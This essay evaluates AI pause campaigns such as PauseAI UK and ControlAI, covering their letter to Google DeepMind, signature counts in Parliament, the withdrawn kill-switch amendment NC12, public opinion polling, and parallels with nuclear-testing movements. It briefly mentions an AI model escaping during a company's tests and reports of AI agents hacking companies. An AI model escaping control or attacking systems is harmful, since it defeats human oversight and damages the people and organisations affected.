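The letter's contents also weaken the case somewhat. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories asked Google to define "deployment" sensibly, publish a timetable for safety reports, and say who tests each model and when. They quoted Google's promise to test models before deployment but did not ask for early access for AISI. If the letter had worked, the clearest signs should have been progress on its three demands, where the record is mixed. Mowshowitz noted that Google published safety results alongside Gemini 3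 Pro, an improvement on 2.5, but still didn't name the outside testers.

Some invented numbers show how little the timing proves. Suppose an observer thinks at first that there is a 20 percent chance that the letter would cause Google to give early access, and a 60 percent chance that Google would give it anyway if the letter had no effect. Once Google does so, the chance that the letter was a cause becomes:

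0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 29 percent

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a document crediting the letter becomes public if the letter was a cause, and only a 0.1 percent chance if it wasn't. Finding such a document would raise the estimated probability that the letter was a cause from 29 to about 98 percent, while not finding one would lower it only to 27 percent. Critics who point to a missing document therefore have only weak evidence, as does a campaign that points to the order of events.

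There is much better evidence that the letter had a smaller effect. Harry Booth of TIME, who had the letter before publication, got a reply from a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who said the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had not answered an earlier press enquiry about sharing the model with governments, and PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* adds that none of the technical reports Google published from April to June named the testers. The disclosure partly met the letter's third demand, for one model. Outcome harvesting is good at finding unplanned results like this. PauseAI UK would have a stronger case if it claimed this disclosure instead of the early access.

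### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI's staff contact British politicians, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. ControlAI calls this a funnel because fewer politicians reach each successive stage.

The fullest public assessment is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI was also able to comment on the draft. The authors declared this conflict of interest and invited criticism of their figures, many of which came from ControlAI.

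| Stage | Result by 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings |
| Signatures | 125 in sixteen months: 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures |
| Debates | Two in the House of Lords |
| Proposed legislation | One amendment, with eleven co-sponsors |
| Enacted legislation | None |

About 48.5 percent of politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after one. This high rate excludes everyone who signed without a meeting. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician who had not yet supported the campaign, meetings produced about 78 signatures (160 × 0.485), and roughly 47 of the 125 signatures came some other way. The authors attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, who had sent more than ten thousand. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about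 two meetings per signature.

The rate also covers only politicians who accepted a meeting, and they were probably more open to the argument than those who didn't. ControlAI says it began by contacting every lawmaker, and the 93 signatures represent under 7 percent of the about 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster. It would be a mistake to expect half of the remaining members to sign if ControlAI met with them.

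Signatories of the statement agree that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and that Britain should bring in binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention a ban on developing superintelligence, which is what ControlAI wants. A signature is therefore only a partial outcome for ControlAI, even as an expression of opinion.

Supporters may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Some pause campaigners would see more investment in AI as a step backwards.

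It is harder to say who caused the two Lords debates. The summary of ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes the campaign as "sparking" them. Torchbearer says in one place that ControlAI "spearheaded" them and in another that they "followed". Only "followed" is safe to use without evidence from the peers who called the debates.

### What happened to amendment NC12

ControlAI's part in the amendment is much clearer. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that ControlAI worked on the proposal with Labour MP Alex Sobel, who put it forward in March 2026 as new clause 12 (NC12) to a government cyber security bill.

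UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations allowing them to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The press and the clause's supporters called it a kill switch, but it was modest. It covered only emergencies involving an AI system already available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to providers of essential services, so a model that escaped during a company's own tests would apparently not have qualified. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

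The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Sobel argued for the clause, with support from another Labour MP, but said "I will not be pushing it to a vote", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. MPs rejected three other amendments by at least 84 votes each and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the debate (2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones has since revived the idea in the House of Lords, proposing a kill-switch amendment with ControlAI's backing, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

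NC12 reached the agenda stage of Schumaker's ladder but went no further. Withdrawing a clause that was certain to lose is normal in Parliament and may have kept ministers friendly. But a vote would have shown the campaign how many of the MPs who signed the statement were willing to oppose the government over it.

The list of co-sponsors raises another problem of attribution. Four of the eleven (Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed, George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne) had signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind seven months earlier, so PauseAI UK might reasonably say it had helped interest them in the subject. If both groups claim credit for these four, a donor who adds up the groups' results will count them twice.

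Another amendment to the bill would have required officials to send AISI technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours (Hansard's list of amendments to the bill (2026)). It closely resembles the change PauseAI UK had said it was proposing. This resemblance is weak evidence that PauseAI UK influenced the amendment, much weaker than the evidence of ControlAI's influence from its acknowledged work with Sobel. MPs didn't vote on this amendment either.

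Ministers decide whether the government accepts an amendment, and ControlAI has had little access to them. The Torchbearer paper counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. It rightly warns that such meetings are the industry's preferred route and one that ControlAI mostly doesn't use. Still, success with backbenchers is weak evidence that ministers would agree to a ban.

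### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, a Torchbearer analysis compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, all well known and relatively successful, that varied in method and size. It concluded that ControlAI recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

Three of the eight are especially useful for checking this. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, called for a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The table below gives their rates, recalculated from the paper's data. "MPs" means members of the House of Commons only. ControlAI's figure assumes that half of its 93 Westminster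 signatories are MPs because, according to the paper, they are almost equally split between the two houses.

| Campaign | All signatories a year | Westminster only | MPs only | Westminster signatories a year per parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 70 | 35 | 23 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 45 | 35 | 22 to 45 |
| Big Ask | At least 118 | At least 118 | At least 118 | At least 6 to 12 |

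ControlAI is ahead of the People's Pledge only if members of the devolved legislatures are counted. Among MPs, who pass most British laws, it has recruited at about the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Its results per employee are respectable but not clearly better than those of the other two campaigns. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, while ControlAI had three, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ControlAI had fewer resources.

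The same problem affects a comparison with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in about two months. The paper reports that this campaign reached 6.8 percent of councillors, while ControlAI reached 8.9 percent of parliamentarians. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 percent of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. The calculation seems to count the 32 devolved politicians who signed but leave the devolved legislatures out of the total. If the signatories and the total are both limited to Westminster, ControlAI reached about 6.6 percent, slightly less than the other campaign.

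The best argument in ControlAI's favour is that its subject was new. A poll had found 61 percent support for a referendum on Europe before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already adopted a net-zero target. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, when only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement about extinction from AI. Thirty-five MPs a year on that subject may well be a greater achievement than 87 on Europe, but there is no agreed way to adjust signature counts for novelty, so readers have to decide how much allowance to make.

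ControlAI's rate also covers only its first sixteen months, while Zero Hour's is an average over five and a half years. Early rates can be higher because campaigns often persuade the most sympathetic people first. ControlAI reported more than 110 British supporters by January 2026 and 125 in early May, so it added fewer than 15 in at least three months, or under 60 a year. The slowdown could be temporary, or it could result from moving effort to other countries. A fairer test would compare the first sixteen months of every campaign.

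Campaigns can also lose supporters. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's support is spread across parties, which should protect it better, but a running total of everyone who ever signed won't show any losses.

The Big Ask shows that shallow commitments sometimes lead to more than deep ones. The 412 MPs who backed it had only signed an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that commits an MP to very little. Yet the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations, and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. It also asked for action on a problem most politicians already accepted. The size of the coalition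 makes it hard to say how much credit belongs to Friends of the Earth, and the number of signatures doesn't show whether the letters, the motion or public opinion mattered most.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down when governments rely on it to control something. The idea is now usually put more simply, as a measure no longer measuring well once it becomes a target. If ControlAI's staff had to maximise signatures, they could approach politicians with little influence over AI policy, or soften the statement until almost anyone would sign it. The total would go up, but each signature would be weaker evidence that Parliament might pass a ban. There is no evidence that they have done this, though about a quarter of the signatories sit in legislatures that could not pass a British ban. PauseAI's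 attendance figures have a similar weakness.

Fundraising adds to the temptation to overstate partial success. Andrea's summary of ControlAI's results says the group has "proven" that its direct approach works, and ends with an appeal to donors and partners. Torchbearer concludes from the speed of recruitment that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. But it has no evidence yet that signatures lead to laws, or that a British law would make superintelligence less likely, and it says that it remains to be seen whether the support will turn into policy. The conclusion could still be right, but the speed of recruitment doesn't establish it.

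A campaign can guard against this by saying beforehand what would count as failure. ControlAI has gone part of the way. It announced that 2026 would be the year to turn its momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change", but didn't say what would qualify, so its supporters could count a sympathetic speech by a minister and its critics could dismiss a new statute. It might instead have said that its approach was failing if, by the end of 2026:

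- neither the government nor the main opposition party had endorsed a binding limit on superintelligence
- fewer than half of the MPs who signed had voted for such a limit or publicly called for one
- most signatories, interviewed by someone independent, could not explain what they had signed.

A campaign would find it uncomfortable to publish conditions like these, and it could fail all three for reasons beyond its control. A donor would still learn more from the conditions than from another fifty signatures.

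Some evaluators would object that fixed targets stop campaigners from learning. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) recommends being willing to change objectives and benchmarks along the way, and Teles and Schmitt think interim goals are at best loose guides. A campaign would be foolish to keep pursuing an amendment after an election had made it irrelevant. The Walton Family Foundation handles this with a formal process for changing a target during a grant. Pause campaigns could do the same in public, keeping the old target on record with the date and reason for the change.

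Donors would have to cooperate, because few campaigns will publish a failure if doing so would lose them their funding. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to back many uncertain projects and expect a considerable number to fail. A funder who did that could reward a campaign for reporting that its briefings had stopped working, and pay it to try something else.

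## Whether a shift in public opinion is progress

Some of the pause campaigns' most favourable numbers come from opinion polls. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and in several surveys since 2025 about two thirds have backed some kind of pause. A poll result is valuable to campaigners only if it makes a halt more likely, and they disagree about how valuable these majorities are.

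### Whether majority support is an achievement

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank founded to advocate oversight of AI. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes AIPI's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns. For a group with that mission, a well-publicised majority is an achievement in itself. Moyer's plan also treats majority opinion as a milestone, one stage before success.

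PauseAI says on its website that the problem is "not a lack of public support for our proposal", because most people already want AI to be slowed down. But the proposal is a global halt, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want AI to go slower without wanting it to stop.

Da Rui and Fournes give a better version of PauseAI's argument. They say that concern about AI is widespread but "almost entirely unorganised", and that politicians feel almost no pressure from it. One European parliamentarian agreed with them but asked for more public support. They compare her position to choosing a restaurant for a date. Nobody blames you if a crowded restaurant turns out to be bad, but an empty one is a risk even if the food is better. They also think worried people keep quiet because they believe few others agree, so each person who speaks up makes it easier for the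 next.

### Agreement, salience, intensity and visibility

These two positions are compatible if they refer to different properties of public opinion.

| Property | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How many people favour a measure when someone asks | A poll question about the measure |
| Salience | How much they care about the issue compared with others | An open question about the country's most important problem |
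| Intensity | Whether it changes how they vote or what they do | Votes, donations, letters, attendance |
| Visibility | Whether politicians can see all this | Interviews with legislators, records of their post |

American gun policy shows that a proposal can have broad public support and still not become law. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate that April, six short of the 60 it needed. A common explanation is that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to base their vote on the issue, and that senators knew this.

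### What the polls found

The best recent polling on a pause is American. Verasight, in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, and the Future of Life Institute, in a 2025 survey, both asked about a pause directly. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a question about a ban. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The surveys in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* covered only the speed of AI development.

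| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause" on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against | The polling company itself |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for | A pause campaign |
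| Pew, February 2026 | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly | A non-partisan research centre |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban "for the time being" on building AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | A group that advocates AI oversight |
| AIPI, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or compulsory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails | The same group |
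| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% for, 25% against | A progressive polling firm |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation |

AP-NORC's sample is one of the most reliable, because NORC recruits its panel by random selection. AIPI used online panels that people choose to join, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how those people differ from everyone else. The Data for Progress result is the hardest to interpret, because Common Dreams doesn't report the question's wording or who paid for the poll.

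Groups that want regulation ran or published several of these polls, but that doesn't seem to explain the majorities. Verasight's figure is close to the Future of Life Institute's. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, participants were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but most still favoured all five regulatory proposals they considered.

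### How the alternative changes the majority

In an AIPI survey, support for a ban on building more powerful systems until research had proved them safe depended heavily on the alternative offered. Against no regulation, 63 percent of respondents chose the ban, and it won by 46 points. Against guardrails, 21 percent of the same sample chose it, and it lost by 45 points. At least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation therefore did not choose it over guardrails.

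The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as mainly a rejection of having no rules. The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 percent when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent when the alternative came with guardrails.

A pause campaigner could fairly object that the guardrails question was also biased. AIPI described guardrails that would prevent AI from "evading human control", and the pause campaigns think nobody knows how to build them. Someone who believed the description had little reason to want a ban. AIPI could have made the question more neutral by saying that experts disagree about whether guardrails would work.

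In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the pause campaigns' goal. But 66 percent preferred guardrails to a ban, so at least 48 percent of the sample (82 + 66 − 100) gave both answers. These people may expect guardrails to provide the control they want. A campaign that counts all 82 percent as supporters of a halt is therefore including many people who would accept guardrails instead.

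Support is also weaker for international action, which PauseAI considers essential. After AIPI told respondents that China might carry on without restrictions, only 55 percent of them, and 49 percent of Republicans, wanted the United States to develop shared safety standards with other countries. A treaty that halts development goes much further than shared standards, so it might well get less support.

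### Whether opinion has moved

A campaign can claim to have shifted opinion only if a pollster has asked the same question more than once. Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest useful series. It asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
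|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in the first eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's open letter both followed in March 2023. The letter may have contributed, but so may the products and the heavy press coverage they received. PauseAI barely existed at the time. It grew mostly over the next three years, while this measure of concern hardly changed.

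Answers to other repeated survey questions have changed more recently. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Pew found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

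People seem to have become more worried about how AI will affect them personally, especially their work. This helps a pause campaign if worried people support whatever slows AI down, but it helps less if retraining schemes or a jobs guarantee would satisfy them. None of these repeated questions is about a pause, so the answers can't show whether support for one has grown.

Answers about the speed of AI development also changed surprisingly little after the alarm of September 2026. Pew found in February that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September, after Coxon's resignation and the reports of AI agents hacking companies. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations worded their questions differently and Pew listed "not sure" as a separate answer. A third poll, also from September, shows that such differences matter. *The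 public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of voters in that poll said AI was moving too fast. Still, the news may have made people who were already worried more worried, which a question about agreement cannot detect.

### Whether people care enough to act

Few Americans considered AI a leading national problem in the first half of 2026. Gallup regularly asks the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", never got more than 1 percent between January and July. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, and 12 percent named immigration.

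This probably understates concern about AI somewhat, since Gallup would presumably count a person who fears losing her job to a chatbot under unemployment. The July survey also came before the events of September. But the November midterm elections don't suggest a dramatic change. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

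Evidence on how strongly people feel is mixed. In Verasight's poll, 36 percent strongly favoured a temporary pause and about 5 percent strongly opposed one. But answering "strongly" in a poll takes little effort. If the poll reflects American adults as a whole, about 95 million of them strongly favour a pause. Roughly 30,000 people wrote to lawmakers through ControlAI's tools, and even if all of them were American, they would be only about one in 3,000 of those supporters. Most of the others had probably never heard of ControlAI, so the gap reflects the campaign's reach as well as people's motivation.

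Data centres are the clearest case of concern about AI entering elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Common Dreams describes how William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, and then called for a pause on developing AI models too. He attached the pause to a concern voters already had, but people who dislike a data centre near their homes may lose interest once the company builds it elsewhere.

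A voter who cares about AI may not know which party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. This may help the campaigns avoid a partisan fight, but it also gives neither party an obvious electoral reason to act first.

### Whether governments follow opinion

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed research on whether public opinion affects policy. He found a detectable effect in about three quarters of the cases that researchers had tested. The effect was stronger on issues people cared about, and it usually remained after researchers allowed for the influence of interest groups and elites.

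Burstein later argued that such estimates were too high because pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, on which politicians have the most reason to listen. In *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006), he studied a random sample of proposals before Congress and found hardly any polling on many of them. Pollsters now ask about AI often, but it ranks low among voters' concerns, so it is less like the issues on which governments are most responsive.

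Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used as a proxy for economic elites. They also scored the main interest groups' support and opposition.

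Middle-income support predicted policy fairly well on its own, but its effect almost disappeared once Gilens and Page included all three influences together. A proposal had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when few affluent people supported it and about a 45 percent chance when many did. The chance was around 30 percent however many middle-income people were in favour.

Critics have challenged this result. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Because the two groups agree so often, it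 is hard to tell which of them politicians are following, so these data don't show that ordinary people have no influence.

Gilens and Page also found that American government is strongly biased towards leaving things as they are. This finding doesn't depend on separating the two groups, and it is more useful to a pause campaign. Proposals that a narrow majority favoured became policy about 30 percent of the time, and even those with 80 percent support did so only about 43 percent of the time. The bias works against a halt to AI development, which would be a very large change, but it should help campaigns that defend something that already exists, such as the state AI laws that Congress has considered overriding. Only 16 percent of AIPI's sample wanted to bar states from regulating AI, so public opinion on that question favours the status quo.

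### Whether protest changes opinion and votes

Large protests usually happen where people already agree with them, so simply comparing places with big and small protests proves little about the protests' effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott, addresses this problem by using the weather on 15 April 2009. That day the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. The paper compares counties where it rained with counties where it stayed dry, after allowing for how likely rain was in each place at that time of year. With that adjustment, whether it rained on the day was close to random and unrelated to local politics.

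Counties where it didn't rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had larger rallies and, later, stronger local Tea Party organisations. Their residents became more supportive of the movement's positions, more of them voted Republican in the 2010 midterms, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Each additional protester produced clearly more than one additional Republican vote, so the protesters' own votes can't account for the effect.

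The method assumes that rain affected later politics only by changing attendance. Jonathan Mellon has questioned such assumptions in general, listing nearly two hundred other things that researchers have linked to the weather. One day's rain seems unlikely to change an election eighteen months later in some other way, but nobody can rule it out.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) suggests that protest can also make an issue more salient to the public. Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that non-violent ones increased press coverage and public concern about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near non-violent protests. This estimate relies on statistical adjustment for differences between counties, so it is weaker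 evidence of causation than the Tea Party study.

Both studies support PauseAI's belief that protest can do more than reflect existing opinion. But the Tea Party had a major party to work through and an election the following year, and the civil rights movement was much larger than any pause campaign. The Tea Party result also seems to depend on what people did after the rally. If so, a march should have much less effect when its participants do nothing afterward.

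### Separating a campaign's effect from the news

Nobody has shown how much the pause campaigns have changed opinion on AI. While the campaigns were growing, people also used chatbots, worried about their jobs, and read about hacking and resignations. A before-and-after poll couldn't separate a campaign's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

A campaign could measure its effect on public opinion by choosing at random where to work first. Suppose ControlAI picked sixty British constituencies, campaigned in a random thirty for six months, and left the other thirty until later. Before and after those six months, an independent pollster would ask people in both groups to name the country's most important problem. National news would reach both groups equally. If the share naming AI rose from 5 to 12 percent where ControlAI had campaigned and from 5 to 10 percent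 elsewhere, the campaign's effect would be 2 points, and outside events would account for the other 5.

To reliably detect a difference between 10 and 12 percent, such an experiment would need interviews with about 3,800 people in each group, and more in practice because neighbours tend to think alike. The comparison would also miss any effect that spread through national newspapers, since they would reach both groups. This matters less for an organisation that works mainly through local organising than for one that relies on television interviews.

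Researchers can more easily measure how events affect public opinion. If someone resigns from an AI company while a survey is under way, researchers can compare people interviewed just before the news with similar people interviewed just after it. The difference would at least show how much of a rise in concern a campaign should not take credit for.

### When a shift in opinion predicts policy

The evidence suggests that a shift in opinion is an early sign of policy change when the issue also becomes more important to people and they still choose the measure over a milder alternative. The sign is stronger if supporters also write, vote or organise in numbers that legislators notice. A rise in agreement alone predicts little, particularly when the measure would overturn the status quo and powerful groups oppose it. These findings come mostly from research on ordinary American legislation,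 so they may apply less well to a global treaty.

By this standard, majority support for a pause in mid-2026 was weak evidence that a pause was coming. Hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem, and most people preferred guardrails when AIPI offered them as an option. The same polls are a better sign for compulsory safety reviews, which 65 percent of AIPI's sample preferred to voluntary ones, though more people would need to care about those too. If 5 or 10 percent of people named AI in Gallup's open question about the country's main problem, and the figure held after news coverage declined, that would be better evidence of progress towards a halt than another poll showing two thirds in favour of one.

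## Whether partial victories weaken or strengthen a movement

A partial victory may cause a campaign to lose the public attention it has gained. When a government passes a modest law or opens talks, supporters can conclude that somebody is now dealing with the problem. Heyrick and Francione predicted this, while Weick's account of small wins implies the opposite.

A partial victory can demobilise a movement even when nobody is misled about what it achieved. Moderates who wanted only the modest law have achieved their goal, and donors may move to causes that look more urgent. The loss also gives opponents a new reason to organise. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Two months later, technology investors and executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, and it later named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

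The momentum prediction is that a win persuades people that action works, so existing members stay, new ones join, and politicians who took a small risk find that it did them no harm.

Attendance figures can't show whether a partial victory weakened or strengthened a movement, because people also leave movements they think have failed. An observer would need to know why they left and what other groups did.

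| Group | Evidence of demobilisation | Evidence of momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Those who leave say the problem is in hand | New members give the win as their reason for joining |
| Moderate allies | They leave the coalition once their measure passes | They back the next demand |
| Donors | Gifts fall although the campaign still has plans to fund | Gifts rise, including from new donors |
| Opponents | They raise money and win exemptions or repeal | They adapt to the measure and stop fighting it |
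| The public | Fewer people call the issue urgent or back the full demand | More people back the full demand |

### The movement against nuclear testing

Campaigns against nuclear weapons closely resemble the pause campaigns, since they also asked rival states to halt a technology those states were racing to develop. Opposition to nuclear tests grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. SANE, the main American group, formed in 1957 and wanted an end to all tests as a first step towards disarmament. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 Women Strike for Peace held demonstrations in about sixty American cities and claimed 50,000 participants.

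Before the movement against nuclear testing got a treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 without a binding agreement. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, lists 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, and three in 1960, all of them French. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the world total was 178, the highest of any year.

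The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Negotiators had failed to agree on how to verify a complete ban. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three.

The treaty failed to halt the development of nuclear weapons, and testing continued underground. By the Arms Control Association's figures, the United States averaged about 25 tests a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. This comparison depends on the baseline, because the earlier period includes the halt in testing, and 45 is less than half of the 96 American tests in 1962. But 1,456 of the 2,056 tests that countries have ever carried out came after 1963.

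The Partial Test Ban Treaty did much better as a public health measure. The three original signatories stopped testing in the open air, although France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980. Fallout declined sharply, and parents had less reason to worry about radioactive strontium in milk.

Public concern about nuclear war fell sharply after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), reports that 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. Boyer thinks the treaty contributed by moving the explosions out of sight and giving people the illusion that the risk had diminished. He also blames the Vietnam War, which drew away many of the same activists. The surveys are five years apart, and the Cuban Missile Crisis ended peacefully between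 them, so they can't show how much of the drop the treaty caused.

The movement's partial victory also came with a concession to its opponents, a political commitment to continue much of what the movement had opposed. The American military chiefs made their support for the treaty conditional on safeguards, including an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

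It is harder to say whether the partial treaty of 1963 delayed a complete ban. It removed the fallout that had given ordinary families a personal stake in the issue. But the dispute over inspections came before the treaty, and might have blocked a complete ban however large the protests were. The treaty also helped later campaigners, because it allowed a third of the parties to demand a conference on amendments, and supporters of a complete ban used this to force one in 1991. Governments concluded a comprehensive treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, yet only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. This record is consistent with the partial treaty demobilising the movement in the 1960s and giving it a useful precedent in the 1990s. A campaign that expects superintelligence within ten years could not wait that long for a similar benefit.

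### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to fit on a placard, and because it was mutual, opponents could not easily accuse its supporters of unilateral disarmament. On 12 June 1982 between half a million and a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn, freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. Voters approved them in nine of the states, and about 60 percent of all votes cast were in favour.

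Congress gave the nuclear freeze movement much less than it asked for. A freeze resolution lost by two votes in the House of Representatives in August 1982. In May 1983 the House passed another by 278 to 149, but it was not binding, and an amendment would have ended the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not also agree on reductions within a set time. Less than three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. The United States carried out 18 nuclear tests in each year from 1982 to 1984.

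The nuclear freeze movement shrank anyway. In the 1984 presidential election, Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. No later American demonstration against nuclear weapons came close to the size of the 1982 march, and in 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE.

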